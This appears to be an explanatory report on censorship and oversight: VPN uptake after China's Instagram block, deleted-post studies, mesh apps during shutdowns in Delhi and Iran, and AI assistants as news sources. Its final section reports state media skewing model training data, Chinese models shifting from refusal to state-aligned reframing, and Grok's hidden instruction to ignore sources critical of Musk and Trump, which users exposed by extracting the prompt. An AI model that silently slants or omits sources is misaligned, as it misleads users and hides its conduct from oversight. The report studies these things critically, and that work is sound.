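A VPN installed for Instagram also gives access to every other blocked site. A researcher who studied the Instagram block told the Open Technology Fund, a US organisation that supports anti-censorship tools, that Chinese Instagram contained little politics before or after it. But views of Chinese-language Wikipedia pages about Tiananmen Square jumped, and people who had just joined Twitter began discussing the Hong Kong protests about a day later. At first, these new users mostly followed entertainers and sports stars.

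In *Fear, Friction, and Flooding*, the political scientist Margaret Roberts (2014) helps explain why a block can have this effect. She groups methods of online control by how they affect people. Besides flooding, she describes fear, which works through the threat of punishment, and friction, which makes information slower or harder to reach. Talgatova's (2026) research review, *Information Control in Autocracies*, concludes from Roberts's later work that to resist censorship, people have to notice that something is missing and want it enough to go looking.

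Instagram's users met both conditions on the same day. Readers of a site that has only been slowed may meet neither, because a slow page looks like an ordinary fault and the delay may be too small to justify getting a VPN. Suppose that finding and learning to use a VPN takes half an hour. A reader who visits a foreign news site twice a week and waits an extra 20 seconds each time loses 40 seconds a week. She would have to use the VPN for 45 weeks to save the time she spent setting it up, so she will probably switch to a faster domestic site instead. Someone who spent half an hour a day on Instagram would regain that half hour on the first day. Many other people lost Instagram at the same time, so VPN tutorials had an immediate audience.

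The government seems able to use this difference. It slowed Google for several years before blocking it completely in 2014, which gave users time to move to Chinese services. In the months after the Instagram block, the government made VPNs harder to use, although it is unclear whether the new users prompted this.

### Which posts the censors removed

People who stay behind the Great Firewall depend on domestic websites, whose own censors delete posts to satisfy the government. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) built a system that downloaded posts from 1,382 sites before the censors reached them and later checked which had disappeared. The sample covered 85 topics in the first half of 2011. The censors removed about 13% of the posts, usually within a day of being posted.

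The researchers identified sudden bursts of posting on each topic and compared the share of posts censors removed during and outside them. The share was on average 27 percentage points higher during bursts about protests or other events that might bring people together outside government control, but hardly changed during bursts about government policy or other news.

Censors removed supportive and critical posts at similar rates. During three events with potential for collective action, including the arrest of the artist Ai Weiwei, they removed about 80% of each. For posts on sensitive policies such as the one-child rule, they removed about 10% of each. They left up a post that accused the officials of a named city of greed and of keeping mistresses, but deleted one that praised the government's housing measures and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings over the demolition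 of his home.

This pattern fits Weingast's account of coordination among citizens. The censors let readers see that many people disliked a policy but concentrated on removing posts about events that might lead readers to expect others to act. They also consistently removed criticism of censorship, which would have helped people notice what was missing.

The finding covers only posts that appeared and then vanished. It misses words that websites blocked automatically and anything people were too frightened to write, and the sample left out Weibo, China's equivalent of Twitter. *Dilemma of Criticism* presents the collective-action explanation alongside the alternative view that the Communist Party tends to ban news that threatens its legitimacy. Talgatova cites several later studies in which censors removed challenges to the Party's political primacy even when nobody was organising anything.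 She also cites a 2025 estimate that about 70% of censored material in China is not political. Collective action was probably a high priority for the censors in 2011, but criticism of the government was not safe in general.

### Beyond one city and one decade

Students at a top university in Beijing are better with technology than most people and probably more curious, which may have made the encouragement work better than it would elsewhere. But many also came from privileged families that do well under the present system, and the students were already fairly well informed, so they had less to learn. The effects were larger among students from poorer households. About a quarter of the participants had dropped out by the final survey, though at similar rates in each group. Chen and Yang have published their data, so others can check the calculations, but only new experiments can show whether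 other people would respond the same way.

Political conditions have also changed. China passed a cybersecurity law in late 2016, which Chen and Yang took as a sign that the government might begin to regulate VPNs. If using a VPN becomes riskier, fear will explain more of the low demand than it did in their experiment.

Demand for uncensored news also varies under censorship. Many Soviet citizens kept listening to Western radio despite the jamming, while Chinese internet users had much more attractive domestic alternatives, including local versions of Facebook and Twitter. Demand can also rise without a new block. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 Increased Censorship Circumvention and Access to Sensitive Topics in China* that people following news of the pandemic also came across unrelated sensitive information. Talgatova's May 2026 review still lists the long-term effects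 of information control on public opinion as an open question.

### Building the habit before a crisis

The Chinese evidence suggests that a spare channel needs regular users before a crisis. Some people will look for one when a crisis begins, but domestic censors may remove most reports of a protest within a day. Newcomers then have only a few hours to find the channel, learn to use it and decide whether to trust it, which regular readers have already done. In the week of the Panama Papers, the encouraged students spent more than twice their usual time on The New York Times.

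Anyone running such a channel should therefore measure what people use it for and be wary of download counts. In the group that received only the tool, at least 28 students activated it for every one who regularly read foreign news. These students watched YouTube for months without taking up foreign news. So although entertainment can bring people back every day, as it did on Instagram and in Cuba's El Paquete, the channel also has to give them a reason to try its reporting in quiet times.

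How far news spreads also depends on whether regular users live together. Three quarters of the students who had a VPN before the experiment shared a room with another user, so much of what they learned reached people who could have found it themselves. Four readers in different rooms would pass a typical story to between one and two other people, while four in the same room would have no other roommates to tell.

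## Phone-to-phone mesh networks and internet shutdowns, 2014 to 2026

A VPN can get its user past a filter, but it needs a working connection. In a shutdown, a government cuts or slows the internet or phone service itself, usually by ordering providers to do so. Indian mobile operators' licences require them to obey such orders, as the Lowy Institute's *Cockroach Janata Party* explains, so officials can disconnect a whole district at once.

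In a mesh network, nearby phones relay messages for one another, usually over short-range Bluetooth radio, to avoid relying on network operators. Protesters have been installing mesh apps since 2014. Students in Delhi used them during a shutdown in July 2026. By October, both main app stores had stopped offering the best-known mesh app in India, on the government's orders.

### How often governments cut the connection

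Governments once treated internet shutdowns as exceptional, but *Digital Hopes, Real Power* (York, 2026) describes them as a routine response to political tension. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* (2026) counts 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar had the most, with 95, followed by India with 65.

These counts are too uncertain for a rise from 304 to 313 to mean much. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, collects reports through a coalition that started with about 70 member organisations in 2016 and now has more than 366, so some of the long-term growth may come from better reporting. But Access Now had listed only 20 disruptions by the Russian government in 2025 when it published its figures, and the government appears to have imposed hundreds or even thousands that year. The Internet Society's *Internet Shutdowns* showed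 96 shutdowns worldwide between January 2025 and January 2026. Much of the difference is probably because Access Now also counts blocks on single platforms such as WhatsApp.

The reasons for the shutdowns matter more for oversight. *Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026) links 64 of the 2025 shutdowns to protests. The authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of these.

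### How a message crosses a crowd

A phone running a mesh app regularly broadcasts a short Bluetooth signal that identifies the app, and it listens for the same signal from other phones. When two phones detect each other, they connect. This step, called discovery, needs no account, phone number or SIM card.

Suppose a protester wants to tell people across a square that there is an ambulance at the north gate. Her phone sends the text to every phone in range, along with a random identification number and a counter that starts at seven. Each phone that receives the message checks the number and ignores the message if it has handled it before, which prevents copies from circulating endlessly. Otherwise, it lowers the counter by one and sends the message to the phones in its own range. The relaying stops when the counter reaches zero, which limits how far the message spreads.

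Each of these steps is called a hop. Bitchat, the app most used in Delhi, allows up to seven. If each hop covers 30 metres, a message can travel at most 210 metres, however dense the crowd is. Some apps also store messages until another phone comes near, so someone who walks from one crowd to another can carry messages between them.

Relaying uses a lot of capacity because every phone repeats every message. If 2,000 people in a square each post one message a minute, each phone may have to relay 2,000 messages a minute, or 33 a second. Designers can reduce this load by having only some phones in a dense crowd relay each message, but a mesh still suits short texts much better than video. The apps encrypt private messages so that the phones relaying them cannot read them, but anyone within range who has the app, including a police officer, can read the public channel.

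### How many phones a mesh needs

Whether the relaying works depends mainly on how many other users each phone can reach. If users are spread evenly, the average is:

neighbours = phones × π × range² ÷ area

A phone with a range of 30 metres covers a circle of about 2,827 square metres. If 2,000 users fill a square of 0.1 km², each has about 57 other users within range. If 20,000 users are spread over a city of 100 km², the average is about 0.6, and more than half have none.

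Mathematicians have found that, among randomly scattered points, a cluster spanning the whole area first forms when each point has about 4.5 neighbours on average. Below that, messages stay within small, separate groups. Reaching 4.5 would take only about 160 users in the square, but about 159,000 in the city. Connecting nearly everyone would take more users than that.

The number of neighbours each user has rises with the square of the range. At 100 metres, which Bluetooth can reach in the open, the city's 20,000 users would have an average of 6.3 neighbours each, enough to form a large cluster. But walls and bodies absorb much of the signal, so 30 metres is more realistic for phones in pockets on a city street. Even at 100 metres per hop, a seven-hop message would travel at most 700 metres.

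### Long-range radio and satellite links

Meshtastic is free software for small radios that cost from around $30 and usually pair with a phone. The radios use LoRa ("long range"), a radio signal that travels a kilometre or more in a town and much further from a rooftop. If each radio had a range of one kilometre, about 143 of them spread across a city of 100 km² would have an average of 4.5 others within reach. LoRa trades speed for range. At about one kilobit a second, a short text takes a second or two, and a two-megabyte photograph would take more than four hours. The police can also trace a radio that transmits, a risk that Toosheh's viewers in Iran avoid because they only receive. Someone has to buy and place the radios before a shutdown, so they are more useful to an organised group than to a crowd.

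Satellite internet can carry video. A Starlink terminal, a dish made by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, exchanges signals with a satellite, which passes the traffic to a ground station that may be in another country. Local operators never handle this traffic, so ordering them to shut down the internet does not stop it. But soldiers or police can seize the dish or jam its signal, and SpaceX can switch it off. Access Now counted 14 cut-offs of satellite services in seven countries in 2025, up from four the year before.

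Starlink also makes its users depend on one owner, Musk, who controls the assistant Grok as well. During a shutdown, a person trying to expose wrongdoing by Grok's developer might have to send the evidence through Musk's satellites.

### From FireChat to Bitchat

FireChat, from the American company Open Garden, was the first mesh app to attract a large protest movement. In September 2014, during the Hong Kong protests that led China to block Instagram, a student leader urged people to install FireChat in case the authorities cut the mobile network. Open Garden reported more than 100,000 new accounts from the city in about a day, though the shutdown never came. FireChat also worked over the ordinary internet, so the number of sign-ups is weak evidence of how many messages went from phone to phone.

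Downloads of Bridgefy rose sharply in Hong Kong in 2019. According to Ullekh (2026), in *CJP Protests*, the BBC reported at the time that protesters were turning to the app in case the internet was cut off. Some of them may have installed it as a precaution and never sent a message with it.

Bridgefy was also unsafe for this purpose. *Mesh Messaging in Large-Scale Protests* (Albrecht et al., 2021) showed that an attacker could track its users, read their private messages, impersonate them, and disable the network with a single malicious message. Bridgefy's makers adopted better encryption, but later research found weaknesses in how they implemented it. A protester who trusts an app like this may be worse off than one who has no app, because the police could learn who was there and whom they contacted.

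Briar's developers took more care over security. The app exchanges messages directly between people who have chosen each other as contacts, which makes it poor at reaching strangers. It uses Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, and sends its traffic through the anonymity network Tor when the internet is available. It has no iPhone version. In May 2023 the Indian government blocked Briar and 13 other apps in Jammu and Kashmir, saying that terrorists used them. Briar's developers challenged the block in court, but the Delhi High Court dismissed the case in July 2024, ruling that national security can override the right to a fair hearing.

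Jack Dorsey, a co-founder of Twitter, released Bitchat in 2025. The first version came with a warning that no outsider had reviewed its security, and within days a researcher found a way to impersonate another user. That September, during unrest in Nepal, people there downloaded it nearly 50,000 times in one day, according to a Bitchat developer cited in Bitcoin Magazine's *Bitchat Mesh App Defies India Cybercrime Notice*. This figure again counts only downloads.

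### Iran's blackouts in 2026

On 8 January 2026, during mass protests, Iran's government cut the country off from the internet almost completely. Iranians were still offline more than 90 hours later, and the government was reportedly targeting Starlink connections too, according to TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026). Rosson and Anthonio cite a US-based rights group's count of 7,002 confirmed killings by 12 February, with more than 11,730 cases still under investigation. In March, during the US and Israeli military campaign, millions of Iranians again had no connection to the outside world.

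Bitcoin Magazine reports that some Iranians turned to Bitchat and a local version of it in January, but does not say how many. A mesh can help neighbours warn each other about a patrol, but it could not carry a video from Tehran to the border because there are almost no phones between towns to relay it.

Some Iranians used Starlink to send video of the killings abroad. By most estimates, Iranians had smuggled in tens of thousands of terminals, although owning one was illegal. If there were 50,000 terminals and each served ten people, they would have connected half a million people, or about one in 180 Iranians. That is enough to inform the outside world, since one person can upload what fifty have filmed, but far too few to let most Iranians see what had happened in the next city. Most had to wait for foreign broadcasts to bring the footage back, as Soviet listeners had done with samizdat.

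### Delhi in July 2026

The Cockroach Janta Party began in May 2026 as an online joke. India's chief justice had compared unemployed young people to cockroaches in remarks about them and fake qualifications, and young Indians took up the name. APC's *From the internet to the streets* (2026) describes how the joke grew into a campaign over the leak of a national entrance exam for medical colleges. Protesters gathered at Jantar Mantar in central Delhi and demanded the resignation of the education minister, Dharmendra Pradhan.

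The government suspended mobile internet around the site several times. One shutdown, from 23 to 25 July, lasted about two days and seven hours and covered the area within 1.5 kilometres of Jantar Mantar, as Azim recounts in *Cost of Access*. A tea seller nearby lost business because most of his customers normally paid by phone.

Several students told Azim that they had used mesh apps, mainly Bitchat. Neha Mukherjee, from Delhi University, said people sent each other short messages about where friends were, which side the police were on and where to charge a phone. Arnab, a student who also joined a protest in Kolkata, said people had installed the app beforehand and used it to share photographs of police beating protesters with batons. Mukherjee's friend Sneha called the app "no substitute for the Internet", and Arnab said it became really useful only when enough people present had it.

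This evidence is better than Hong Kong's, because the internet really was off and the students described particular messages. But it comes from a handful of people, and there are no published figures for how many messages were delivered. SFLC.in, an Indian digital-rights group, reported that many protesters had trouble communicating or calling emergency services during the shutdowns, so the mesh cannot have served everyone. Some of those who knew most refused to talk, and one protester told Ullekh that it was better not to volunteer much about the technology, since the government would be watching.

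People in India downloaded Bitchat 65,462 times in the 30 days to 24 July, and all but 27 of those downloads came in the last seven days. If users had been spread evenly over the shutdown zone, about 11,250 people would have needed the app for each user to have, on average, 4.5 others within a range of 30 metres. That is more than a sixth of India's downloads that week. The crowd at Jantar Mantar was much denser than the rest of the zone, so a mesh could work well there and still not reach people a few streets away.

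### The three-hour notices

At 11:16 pm on 23 July, the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre, a Home Ministry agency, gave GitHub three hours to disable three project folders containing Bitchat's code and its Android installation files. GitHub is the main site where developers publish software. Dorsey posted the notice on X the next day.

The Tech Trace's *The Indian govt's crackdown on Bluetooth-enabled messaging apps that wasn't?* reports that the agency, which also targeted GitHub, sent Google a notice the same evening to remove Bitchat, Briar and Bridgefy from its Play Store, and sent Apple one to remove Bitchat and Bridgefy. Both notices also set a three-hour deadline, whereas the rules had allowed 36 hours until February. A telecom executive said mobile operators had also received an order to block such apps.

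The agency argued that the apps let people communicate anonymously, with no company that could hand over records, and that rioters or terrorists could use them to evade lawful restrictions. Police do lose a source of evidence when messages bypass the operators. But the notices also listed internet shutdowns among the restrictions that the apps helped people evade. By that reasoning, any backup channel would be dangerous because it still works when the government has switched the others off.

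The legal basis was also disputed. Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act lets the government block online material after a committee has reviewed the case and officials have recorded their reasons. The July notices relied on a different section, under which a company that ignores an official notice can lose its legal protection for what users post. Tech Policy Press' *Bitchat GitHub Takedown Shows India Redrawing Its Perimeter of Online Control* argues that this let the government avoid Section 69A's safeguards. The Internet Freedom Foundation objected to the blocking in *The blocking of BitChat's code on GitHub is unconstitutional and authoritarian* (2026).

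Then the government apparently changed its mind. A technology executive told The Tech Trace that officials had told the companies orally on 24 July that they did not have to remove anything. GitHub said it had left the code up because it first gives account owners a chance to appeal. All three apps were still in the stores on 29 July, according to CyberPeace's *When Bluetooth Became a Battleground* (2026). The government gave no public explanation. The public might never have learned of the notices without Dorsey's post and the leaks to journalists.

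Pradhan resigned, and the organisers called off the protest on 25 July after 36 days. Little of the credit belongs to the mesh apps, because nearly all the downloads came in the final week or so, when the protest was already national news.

### The removal in October

In October the movement was campaigning again, this time for the Chief Election Commissioner to resign over changes to the voter rolls. On 3 October Dorsey posted a notice in which Apple said it would remove Bitchat from its Indian store at the IT ministry's demand. According to The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026), the notice cited Section 69A and said the app "includes content that is illegal in India". Bitchat has no server to store content on. The Hitavada's *Bitchat’s removal* (2026) reports that the app was also gone from Google's Play Store by 6 October, and that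 unnamed government sources called it a law-and-order concern.

The Indian government was on firmer legal ground than in July. On 16 June it had blocked the messaging service Telegram for six days, which affected 150 million Indians according to *No Safe Harbour* (Narayan, 2026). Three days later, the Delhi High Court ruled that Section 69A of the IT Act allows the government to block whole platforms as well as particular content, *S.69A IT Act Empowers Centre To Block Entire Intermediary Platform* (Saxena, 2026) reports. Apple has also removed Bitchat from its App Store in China on the orders of the country's internet regulator, according to *Apple Removes Dorsey’s Bitchat From China App Store Over Rules* (Islam).

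Removing an app from a store does not disable the copies already on people's phones. A mesh in a packed square needs only about 160 copies, so the students who installed Bitchat in July could probably still form one. The removal does more damage over time, as people replace their phones, old copies miss security fixes, and newcomers cannot join easily. Android users can install an app from a file that a friend passes on, but iPhone users depend almost entirely on Apple's store. Apple also closed the test version to Indians, according to Prokerala's *Apple removes 'Bitchat' from 'India App Store' after MeitY order* (2026).

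A mesh has no chokepoint once it is running, but almost everyone gets the app from Apple or Google, both American companies. Installing three mesh apps instead of one protects a user against a flaw in any one of them. It gives much less protection against an order to Apple and Google, which could remove all three from the stores at once. The July notices were an attempt to do this. People who want a mesh to survive such an order need to install the app and keep copies of the installation files while the stores still offer it.

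### What helped oversight during the shutdowns

The mesh helped the students most by letting them act together on the spot. They could record the police without it, because phone cameras work offline. Everyone on the public channel could see the same warning about a police barricade, and people in the crowd already knew that many others were there, but they could not tell who had posted the warning. Bitchat asks for no name or phone number. This protects the sender, but it also lets a police officer send a hundred false warnings, and a shutdown cuts off the news sites and contacts people would normally use to check them.

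Bitchat keeps no archive that a court or reporter could consult a month later, though phones may store public messages briefly to relay them. A protester who wants a photograph to count as evidence has to save the original with the time and place it was taken and give a copy to someone outside the crowd.

It was simple to carry that copy out of the Delhi zone. The edge was 1.5 kilometres from Jantar Mantar, about a 20-minute walk, and the internet worked beyond it. Relaying the copy the same distance at 30 metres a hop would take 50 hops, and Bitchat allows at most seven. Sneha said she and her friends had made videos from photographs they received over the mesh, to post on Instagram once they were back online.

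In a national blackout, people can't simply walk to an area that still has internet access. In October 2025 Tanzania's government cut the internet for five days around an election while its forces shot protesters and bystanders. The activist Maria Sarungi told Access Now that citizens filmed the killings and that she and others managed to upload the footage in small batches. After the blackout, this footage became central to documenting what had happened. The evidence survived because many people had kept their own recordings, but most Tanzanians could not see it during the shutdown, when public pressure would have been most useful.

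### Tufekci on easy coordination

Even a mesh that worked perfectly might not strengthen a movement. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci argues in *Twitter and Tear Gas* (2017) that digital tools let protests grow large before the people in them have learned to work together. Organisers of the 1963 March on Washington spent about six months arranging buses, food, sound equipment and speakers. The work was tedious, but through it people learned to divide up tasks, settle arguments and make decisions that others would accept.

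A movement that fills a square within days can skip this work and so fail to develop the ability it builds. Tufekci saw this at Istanbul's Gezi Park in 2013. When the Turkish government offered to talk, the protesters had no agreed way to choose who should speak for them or to decide what to accept. She also argues that governments have learned to read crowds differently. The quarter of a million people in Washington in 1963 were evidence of an organisation that could do much more, but a crowd of that size today may be the most its movement will ever manage.

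She wrote about social media, but her argument applies even better to a mesh network, which forms when people with the app gather and disappears when they go home, leaving no list of members and no shared record. By contrast, Solidarity in Poland kept its printers and distributors through seven years underground, and TISZA's 2,500 local groups in Hungary continued to exist between rallies.

The Delhi protests fit Tufekci's argument less well. They lasted 36 days and the minister resigned, which is more than many better-organised movements have achieved. The protesters returned in October with a new demand, so part of the movement had survived the summer, though perhaps mainly as an online following that could gather again quickly. The second campaign is the better test of Tufekci's argument, because changing how an election commission works is harder than removing one minister. In late October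 the protesters were still calling for the commissioner to resign.

Preparing for a shutdown can build some of the ability that Tufekci describes. Someone has to persuade people to install the apps, test them, agree on meeting points and decide who keeps the recordings. In Delhi, established organisations did part of this work. SFLC.in published guides to communicating offline, and its free helpline received more than 500 requests, according to APC. A petition against the shutdown also reached the Delhi High Court, where the lawyers will need dated records of what the government cut off.

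## AI assistants as a news channel, and who can change their answers, 2022 to 2026

Everyone affected by an internet shutdown knows about it, but users of an AI assistant may never find out that someone has changed its answers about a scandal, because they still get an answer. How much this threatens oversight depends on how many people learn about public affairs from assistants and on who can change the answers.

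### How many people use assistants for news

ChatGPT brought assistants to a mass audience in late 2022. By 2026, 10% of people across the countries surveyed used an AI chatbot for news in a given week, up from 7% a year earlier, according to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026). The figure was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and only 1% of people called AI their main source of news. The Reuters Institute's podcast *Digital News Report 2026. Episode 4* (2026) gives 14% for South Korea and 4% for the United Kingdom, the lowest of any country. By comparison, 54% got news from social media and video networks, according to The Online Citizen's *Social media overtakes news websites globally as trust falls to record low* (2026).

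On these figures, assistants are not yet a chokepoint for news, because capturing all of them would leave 99% of people with their main news source intact. But the figures exclude the AI summaries that search engines place above their results, and they count only what people think of as news.

The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026*, published in October 2026, covers nine countries, including the United States, Japan and Argentina. Simon, a co-author, summarises the findings in *AI is becoming an information gateway* (2026). In the week before the survey, 57% of people had seen or used AI-generated answers in a search engine. About 38% had used generative AI to get information, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024, but only 9% had used it for news.

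The wider figure matters more for oversight. The Post Office's call centre told sub-postmasters that nobody else was having trouble with Horizon. A sub-postmaster with the same problem today might ask an assistant whether other branches had reported shortfalls, and would probably describe this as looking something up. But seeing a summary above a list of links does not mean relying on it, and most of the 57% may have been searching for recipes or train times.

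People also use assistants to judge other channels. A third of those who use chatbots for news have asked one whether a news source is reliable. The Reuters Institute found that this use ranks highly in Hong Kong and Turkey, where the press is less free, and in Hungary and Romania, where trust in news is low. A captured assistant could therefore tell readers not to believe an honest report they got from another channel.

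### State media in the training data

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, so anyone who publishes enough text there can influence a model without access to the company that builds it. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents six studies testing whether governments that control their own media already have this influence.

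Researchers began with two collections of Chinese articles that the state had shaped. One held 530,694 newspaper articles based on scripts from the central government. The other held 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches the political thought of President Xi Jinping. The researchers then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public training dataset, for documents that shared long sequences of words with these articles. They found matches in about 3.1 million of its 189 million documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share with matches ranged from about 3% to 24%.

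Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news websites, so a developer who excluded those sites would remove little of the copied text.

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it in their models. The researchers picked 20-word phrases typical of the state articles and gave each model the first ten words. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. Their training data therefore probably included the state's wording.

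In the third study, the researchers took Llama 2, an open-weight model that had seen little Chinese text, and trained it further on scripted news, on other state-controlled news about the same subjects, or on random Chinese web pages. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model answered questions in Chinese more favourably to China's government than the original model did almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The other two sets of documents had a weaker effect in the same direction. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model said that it was, while a version trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democracy.

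The 6,400 articles are few compared with the matching documents in CulturaX, which contains almost 500 times as many. But the experiment added these articles at the end of training, to a small model that knew little Chinese. The same number scattered through the training data of a large commercial model would probably do much less. The 80% measures how often the answers became more favourable, not how much more favourable they became.

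The fourth and fifth studies tested commercial models by asking the same questions in Chinese and English. Models tend to draw more on text in the language of the question, so state media should have a stronger effect on the Chinese answers. Nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, without knowing which language each came from. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time. When the question was not about China, they chose the Chinese answer about half the time, as they would by chance. Using an AI model as the judge, the researchers found a similar gap with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

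The last study covered 37 countries, including Hungary, each home to at least 70% of the speakers of its language. The less free a country's media were, the more favourable the answers in its language tended to be towards its government, compared with the answers in English. In the countries with the freest media, answers in the local language differed little from those in English or were slightly more critical.

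This is a correlation, and Waight and colleagues accept that each study on its own could have a more innocent explanation. People writing in Chinese might describe China more warmly than people writing in English even if the state scripted nothing. The researchers also admit that they could identify only part of what the state had influenced and had no commercial model trained without state media for comparison. Their argument depends on the six results together, and the third study makes it much stronger because they could see the answers change as they added the articles.

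Most of the commercial models Waight and colleagues tested were out of date by the time their paper appeared. They have repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies with newer models, found the same pattern, and posted the results on the project's website. The newer models completed more of the state's phrases than the older ones had.

A government that captures its country's media can therefore gain some influence over foreign AI assistants, perhaps without meaning to. Independent publishers may add to this influence when they block crawlers or charge for their articles, because articles from state-owned outlets are often free.

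Outsiders could examine CulturaX because it is public, but developers also buy data that nobody else will see. Klonick and DiResta (2026), in *Invisible Source Skew*, describe an August 2026 auction of internal records from Spirit Airlines, a bankrupt American carrier. Google won with a bid of $10 million for a collection that includes about 100 million emails, though the sale was not yet final when they wrote. Regulators and historians might have learned a good deal from these records about how the company failed, but the records may end up as training data for a single developer.

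### From refusing to reframing

Developers have more direct control over what a model refuses, which they set in post-training. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) measured refusals by asking models to repeat Wikipedia pages. The Chinese assistant DeepSeek refused 30.9% of the pages on subjects that China censors heavily, while OpenAI's GPT-5 refused 0.4%.

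A user who gets a refusal at least knows that something is missing. In February 2025, DeepSeek refused a request to repeat Wikipedia's text on Taiwan. By April, it responded to the request with a different text that described Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China".

*How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar change across four generations of Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The researchers tested nine small models that can describe pictures, seven of them Chinese, and collected 21,708 answers. Most questions asked for a description of a politically sensitive image, such as a photograph of the 1989 Tiananmen protests. The researchers counted refusals separately from "state-aligned framing", which meant answers that promoted the government's version of events.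 Some answers described a column of tanks as a military parade, or a detention camp as a vocational training centre.

| Qwen model, oldest first | Answers that refused | Answers with state-aligned framing | Typical length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 9.0% | 4.8% | 203 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 5.4% | 7.2% | 328 |
| Qwen3-VL | 2.0% | 21.4% | 893 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4.6% | 33.0% | 806 |

Part of this rise may have causes other than censorship. The later models were somewhat larger, and the last had a different design, so they may have recognised more of the people and events in the pictures. A model that does not recognise the Tiananmen tanks cannot repeat the official account of them. Longer answers also have more room for slanted phrases.

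The labels are uncertain too. Two AI models labelled every answer, and three human experts checked a sample of 200. Judged by the experts' majority view, the models missed more than half of the slanted answers but wrongly flagged few others, which suggests that the true rates are higher. But the experts often disagreed about what counted as slanted.

The pattern across subjects is better evidence that someone shaped the answers. The Chinese models gave state-aligned answers on 18.4% of sensitive images, compared with 5.9% for the other models. On politically harmless images, the figures were 3.5% and 0.4%. A general difference in ability is unlikely to widen the gap that much. However, Yang and colleagues could not see how the companies had trained their models, so they cannot say how much of the gap comes from post-training. Every model they tested, including the two from outside China,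 was also more likely to give the official version when asked in Chinese, as one would expect if state media in the training data also had an effect.

American developers have also moved away from plain refusals. GPT-5 refused 1.2% of all the Wikipedia pages, compared with 3.9% for its predecessor GPT-4.1, but it sometimes offered a "neutral" summary or a version with passages removed. For many users a summary is more helpful than a refusal, but it also lets the developer decide what a neutral account of a massacre or a harassment scandal should leave out.

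### Grok's hidden instructions in 2025

Retraining a model takes time and money. A developer can change an assistant much faster by editing its system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation and that users do not normally see. In 2025 the public learned of several such changes to Grok, the assistant made by Elon Musk's company xAI.

In February, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said an employee had added it without approval, and the company removed it. In May, Grok began raising claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Waight and colleagues note that xAI acknowledged a change to Grok's software had steered it towards a particular political topic. The company blamed an unauthorised edit to the system prompt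 and began publishing its prompts. In July, Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI had told it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI apologised and withdrew the instructions.

The May and July changes were so crude that users noticed almost at once. The February change is the clearest example of capture, because it protected the company's owner from criticism without making Grok behave strangely. Someone who asked about misinformation on X would have received a sensible answer with certain sources left out. Users discovered the instruction only because they could get Grok to repeat it.

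Publishing the prompts makes this kind of change riskier for a developer. But outsiders cannot easily confirm that the published prompt is the one in use, and they cannot use it to detect instructions the developer has built into the model through post-training.

### What an assistant looks up

A change to retrieval can affect millions of answers at once. Between 18 July and 7 August 2026, the discussion site Reddit supplied a steady 3.83% of the sources ChatGPT cited in its searches. That share began to fall on 8 August, the same day ChatGPT started sending out search queries differently, and was down to 0.52% by 14–17 August. OpenAI did not explain the fall. Klonick and DiResta take the figures from Promptwatch, a company that analyses how often brands appear in AI answers.

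Such changes are hard to trace. Outsiders spent weeks trying to explain an earlier, similar drop in September 2025, from about 10% to 2%, without settling the question. Google had stopped letting automated tools fetch 100 search results at once around that time, and some analysts thought this had cut ChatGPT off from many Reddit pages. Others doubted that it could explain so large a fall and suspected that OpenAI had also reduced its use of Reddit.

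There may have been good reasons to cite Reddit less, since forum posts are often wrong and companies try to plant favourable ones. But forums are valuable for oversight because people in the sub-postmasters' position could use them to find out that others have the same problem.

A source can also deteriorate while assistants keep citing it. xAI launched Grokipedia, an AI-written encyclopedia, in October 2025. According to Klonick and DiResta, it seems not to have updated any article since 24 April 2026. An analysis of more than 34,000 of its pages found that Grokipedia had not accepted or rejected any suggested correction for over three months. More than 13,000 suggestions were pending. By one estimate, AI systems had cited Grokipedia about 356,000 times, with ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode citing it most often.

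Competing assistants offer less protection when they rely on the same source. A user who distrusts Grok may switch to ChatGPT and still receive an answer based on an encyclopedia owned by Musk. If xAI altered an article, the change could reach several companies' products at once. Many assistants also use Wikipedia, but anyone can see each edit to it and who made it.

Klonick and DiResta argue that ordinary product decisions can change what the public learns, and that no one outside the companies can inspect those decisions. They do not accuse anyone of manipulation in these cases, but a deliberate change could look exactly the same from outside.

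### Assistants that people did not choose

Companies also decide where people come across an assistant. About 25% of people in the nine-country survey had seen AI summaries on their devices, and 21% had seen them in social media or messaging apps, according to fg-zettelkasten's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), an academic's notes on the survey report. A phone maker or search company had put an assistant in front of these people, who had not necessarily chosen to use one.

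A default matters because most people use AI to save effort. Simon reports that 64% chose speed and ease as a main reason for using it, and only 21% said it gave them more reliable information than other sources. Someone who already sees an answer at the top of the screen has little reason to open a second assistant.

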